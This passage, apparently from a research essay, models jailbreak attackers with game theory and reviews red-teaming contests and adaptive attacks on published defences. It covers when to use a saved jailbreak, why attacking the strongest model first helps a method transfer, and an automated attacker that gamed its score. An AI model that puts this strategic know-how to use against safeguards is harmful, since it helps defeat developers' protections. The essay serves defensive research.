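Attackers also choose when to strike. The blogger dlscience, in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, describes a rational attacker who has found a jailbreak and can save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months, while its value grows by one unit each time the models' capabilities double, which takes τ months. Waiting Δ months is then worth

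2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait 13 months, and one whose jailbreak has a half-life of two months should use it immediately.

Nobody knows how many attackers plan like this, though dlscience thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do. If so, the attacks researchers can observe come disproportionately from less patient or less strategic people, and a model fitted to those attacks would underestimate how rational the other attackers are.

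### A hundred attackers and target C

In the security games described so far, the defender's payoff is an average over attackers. This makes sense if each attack does separate damage. But one person who finds a working jailbreak can post it for everyone, so a developer may care more about whether anyone succeeds than about how often attackers succeed.

Under the spread coverage (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), 4.8 percent of quantal attackers with λ = 0.76 choose target C. If 100 of them choose independently, the chance that at least one tries C is

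1 − (1 − 0.048)^100,

or about 99 percent. Not every attempt succeeds, because a guard protects C a fifth of the time, but the chance that at least one does is still 98 percent.

| Coverage of A, B, C | Chance that one attacker chooses C | Chance that at least one of 100 tries C | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 21% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
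| Spread (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 4.8% | 99% | 98% |
| Maximin (0.262, 0.103, 0.635) | 0.1% | 10% | 4% |

A hundred perfectly rational attackers would not choose C under any of these coverages. Mistakes make each attacker less effective, but they also lead the group to try more targets.

This can reverse the ranking of the defences. On the average attack, the defender does much better with the spread coverage (−0.85) than with maximin (−2.38). But if the defender's loss is the single worst success among the 100 attacks, the expected loss is about 9.9 with the spread coverage, because someone almost certainly succeeds at C. With maximin it is about 5.2, because the worst success is usually at A. Maximin protects less well against a much larger group, since the chance that someone succeeds at C rises to about a third with 1,000 attackers.

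These figures assume that people choose independently, which isn't true when they copy each other. If the 100 attackers form ten groups and everyone follows their group's leader, there are only ten independent choices, and the chance that anyone tries C falls to 39 percent.

Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody in the community has thought of the idea behind C, and that otherwise each person chooses C 9.6 percent of the time. Each person's average chance of choosing C is still 4.8 percent, but the chance that someone tries it is only about 50 percent. If exactly half the people knew the idea, that chance would stay at 99 percent. A community is therefore less thorough when its members share blind spots, but not when they merely differ from one another.

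Automated attacks show how far the independence calculation can be off. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one attack on a defended Llama model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single try. If every forbidden request had been equally easy, 100 independent tries would have broken 99 percent of them, but the attack broke only 67 percent. Some requests were much harder than others, and such variation always lowers the share broken within a given number of tries. The paper includes a formula for predicting results beyond 100 tries, which allows for varying odds and for requests that never succeed, but it fitted too poorly to be trusted.

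Once someone has succeeded, though, copying multiplies the damage. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the 44 attacks selected from those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks selected from those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Someone who wants a jailbreak that others can use widely may therefore have good reason to attack the hardest model first, a choice that would count as a mistake in a behavioral model like SUQR.

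### Where average behaviour still matters

Many harms grow with use. If a jailbreak helps people write fraudulent emails, a developer would rather have 50 people using it than 5,000, even though the safeguard has failed in both cases. The speed of repair matters for the same reason. A jailbreak used 50 times a day is used 500 times if the developer takes ten days to fix it, and 100 times if the developer takes two. Majumdar and Chavan's simulations likewise show that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

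Account bans also reduce an individual's chance of success much more than a community's. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and each failed attempt carries a 5 percent risk of a ban. Someone with one account then has only a 17 percent chance of succeeding before losing it, whereas without bans they would eventually succeed if they kept trying. But among 100 such people, at least one is still almost certain to succeed. Prospect theory also applies to how people react to the risk of a ban, because that risk makes each attempt a gamble with a possible loss.

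Kim, Choo and colleagues suggest that a developer treat areas such as coding, medicine and law as targets and divide a limited number of reviewers among them. A reviewer achieves little in an area that nobody attacks, so it helps to know where attacks usually occur. Kim and colleagues note that security games assume a very strong adversary, and they list weaker, more realistic attackers as a subject for further research.

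### Planning for the strongest attacker

Computer security, by contrast, usually ignores attackers' average behaviour. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should be judged by the strongest attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

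The experiment also compares individuals with a crowd. More than 500 people competed against some of the defences, and 29 of the competition's scenarios overlapped with those used to test an automated search.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. Even the best of them missed about a quarter of the weaknesses that the group found, and the other two did worse than the automated search. Comparing the group with the search is somewhat unfair to the search, which had one run per scenario, while up to 500 people each started separately. Those separate starts are also why the group is so effective.

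This strongly supports the worst-case approach when the question is whether a safeguard can be broken at all. The crowd finds nearly everything an ideal attacker would, and the developer can plan for it without estimating anyone's λ. However, Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, and they accept that filters that fail against determined attackers can still be useful against casual ones.

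Most game-theoretic work on jailbreaking also assumes that attackers optimize. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a model against a second model that learns to attack it, and the two models' rewards need not be exact opposites. *MAGIC* (2026) does something similar but has the attacker move first, because a model receives the prompt before it answers. In practice both orders occur, since the developer commits to a trained model before attackers choose their prompts, and the model then responds to each prompt.

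But assuming an optimal attacker can sometimes be the riskier choice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that creates a fake weak point, where the model seems to comply but gives a harmless, useless answer. A best-responding attacker goes for the apparent weak point every time, so the defender can concentrate all its effort there. But an attacker who picks another disguise 40 percent of the time, through error or curiosity, would avoid the trap on those attempts and meet little resistance. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium has the same weakness at target C, and a quantal model would help the defender notice it here.

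### Attackers that are language models

Language models have their own biases, though human biases might no longer matter if software chooses the attacks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one model from the GPT-4 era scored higher than people in games, 0.78 to 0.72. Later models do better, but not uniformly.

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four openly available models play 144 small games that people had also played. Three of the models made choices like people's, which fitted a player who responds as if the opponent chooses at random. The fourth, the reasoning model GPT-OSS, played as if it thought roughly one step further ahead, and its choices were less noisy. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reviews research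 in which more capable models also tended to play closer to equilibrium. In one experiment, players had to guess two thirds of the average guess. The equilibrium answer is 0, but people guessed about 37 on average and leading models about 18.

Teo's own experiments used smaller and older models, which failed to adapt. When people repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a common fund, they gradually give less, but the models kept giving the same amount or more. An attacker that did not learn from earlier rounds would be easy to defend against. But the program surrounding the model can record what worked and feed it back, as Nasr and colleagues' search did, so attack software does not have to rely on the model to learn.

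Quantal response may not describe language models well either. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, analysed 1,855 games among seven language models. In a bluffing game, assuming that each language model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted new choices at least as well as every quantal response model they tried. Describing the game differently raised one language model's bluffing rate from 8 percent to about 66 percent and left another's near 59 percent. The fitted λ also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Whoever runs an automated attacker can therefore change its λ, so a defender can't rely on it as a stable trait.

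Automated attackers also make systematic errors, but different ones. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack software sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving anything, for example by repeating a phrase until the target model echoed it. Their search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attackers built on newer models may well have since overtaken the best human participant.

Automation mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes. One person can now make as many attempts as a crowd, which favours planning for the worst case. But people still decide what to ask for, which company's model to attack and when to give up, so their preferences affect which harms occur and how often.

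### Best responder, noisy individual or crowd

| | Best responder | Noisy individual | Crowd that searches and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on C under the spread coverage | Never | 4.8 percent of the time | Almost certain eventually, unless everyone overlooks it |
| Effect of one success | None | None in quantal response, more attacks of the same kind in SHARP | Many people reuse the method |
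| Effect of more attackers | More attacks on the same target | More attacks in the same proportions | More weaknesses found |
| Most useful for | Finding the most tempting target | Estimating how often each harm occurs | Estimating how long a safeguard will last |

The perfectly rational attacker in security games knows every option and its odds, which makes it a poor description of individual jailbreakers. An attacker who chooses noisily and learns from experience is more plausible. But a rational attacker who had to discover the odds would also spread attempts over many options and return to what worked, and the available data do not distinguish between the two. None of the evidence supports applying a λ from the guards-and-treasure game to jailbreaking.

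Of the three descriptions, the crowd fits a jailbreak community best. It depends on individuals being noisy or at least different from each other, since otherwise they would all try the same thing. The behavioural models include this variation, which perfect rationality leaves out. But their main practical result, coverage tuned to the average attacker, carries over least well.

### A test on competition logs

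Competition records could settle part of this question. Dziemian and colleagues' contest is a good candidate because participants could switch freely between models and scenarios. Each participant started on the first model in their list by default, but the order varied between participants, so researchers could separate the effect of a model's position from the appeal of the model itself.

The options would be every combination of a model and a scenario, plus stopping. Thirteen models and 37 scenarios give 457 combinations after excluding the eight scenarios with images for the three models that could not handle them. One model joined only in the second wave, so the list of options has to change over time. The analysis would need the raw logs, because the published figures leave out exact repeats of an attack, which show how persistent people are.

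At least five models should compete:

- A baseline in which people usually stay with their current combination and otherwise choose according to general popularity. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's result shows why a simple baseline is necessary.
- A best responder who picks the combination with the highest expected prize, with a small chance of random play so that one unexpected choice does not rule the model out.
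- Quantal response with a single λ.
- A weighted sum of visible features, like SUQR, covering the prize, the type of scenario and the position in the list.
- A learner that reacts to its own successes and failures, like SHARP, with a version that also reacts to other people's.

The expected prizes must reflect only what a participant had seen by that point. Using the final success rates would assume participants knew things they did not, and would make reasonable exploration look like error.

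Researchers would fit each model to some of the participants and score it on the others by summing the log probabilities it gave to their choices. They could also fit the models to the first wave of the contest and score them on the second. Most attempts probably repeat the previous combination, so the decision to switch and the choice of which combination to try next need separate scores. A small group made most of the attempts, so one version of the results should also weight each person equally. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* accounts for differences between people by giving each participant a separate baseline, and the same method would work here.

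Quantal response would pass if one λ predicted the choices of new participants in both waves better than the baseline and the best responder did. If the learning model predicted those choices much better than the others, attackers would depart from the standard theory mainly because they have to discover the odds, rather than because they make random errors.

A model that predicts individual attackers well may still describe the group badly, so the models should also predict how many attempts it takes before anyone breaks each combination. Independent attackers would need fewer attempts than people who share the same few ideas. Copying between attackers is harder to study in a contest, where participants have a reason to keep their methods secret. Dated forum posts would show it better, but they rarely record failed attempts.

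Few people could run this test today, because the organizers gave the full data only to the British and American government AI institutes. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. The results would also show only how people search for attacks when competing for prizes, not which harms a malicious user would choose.
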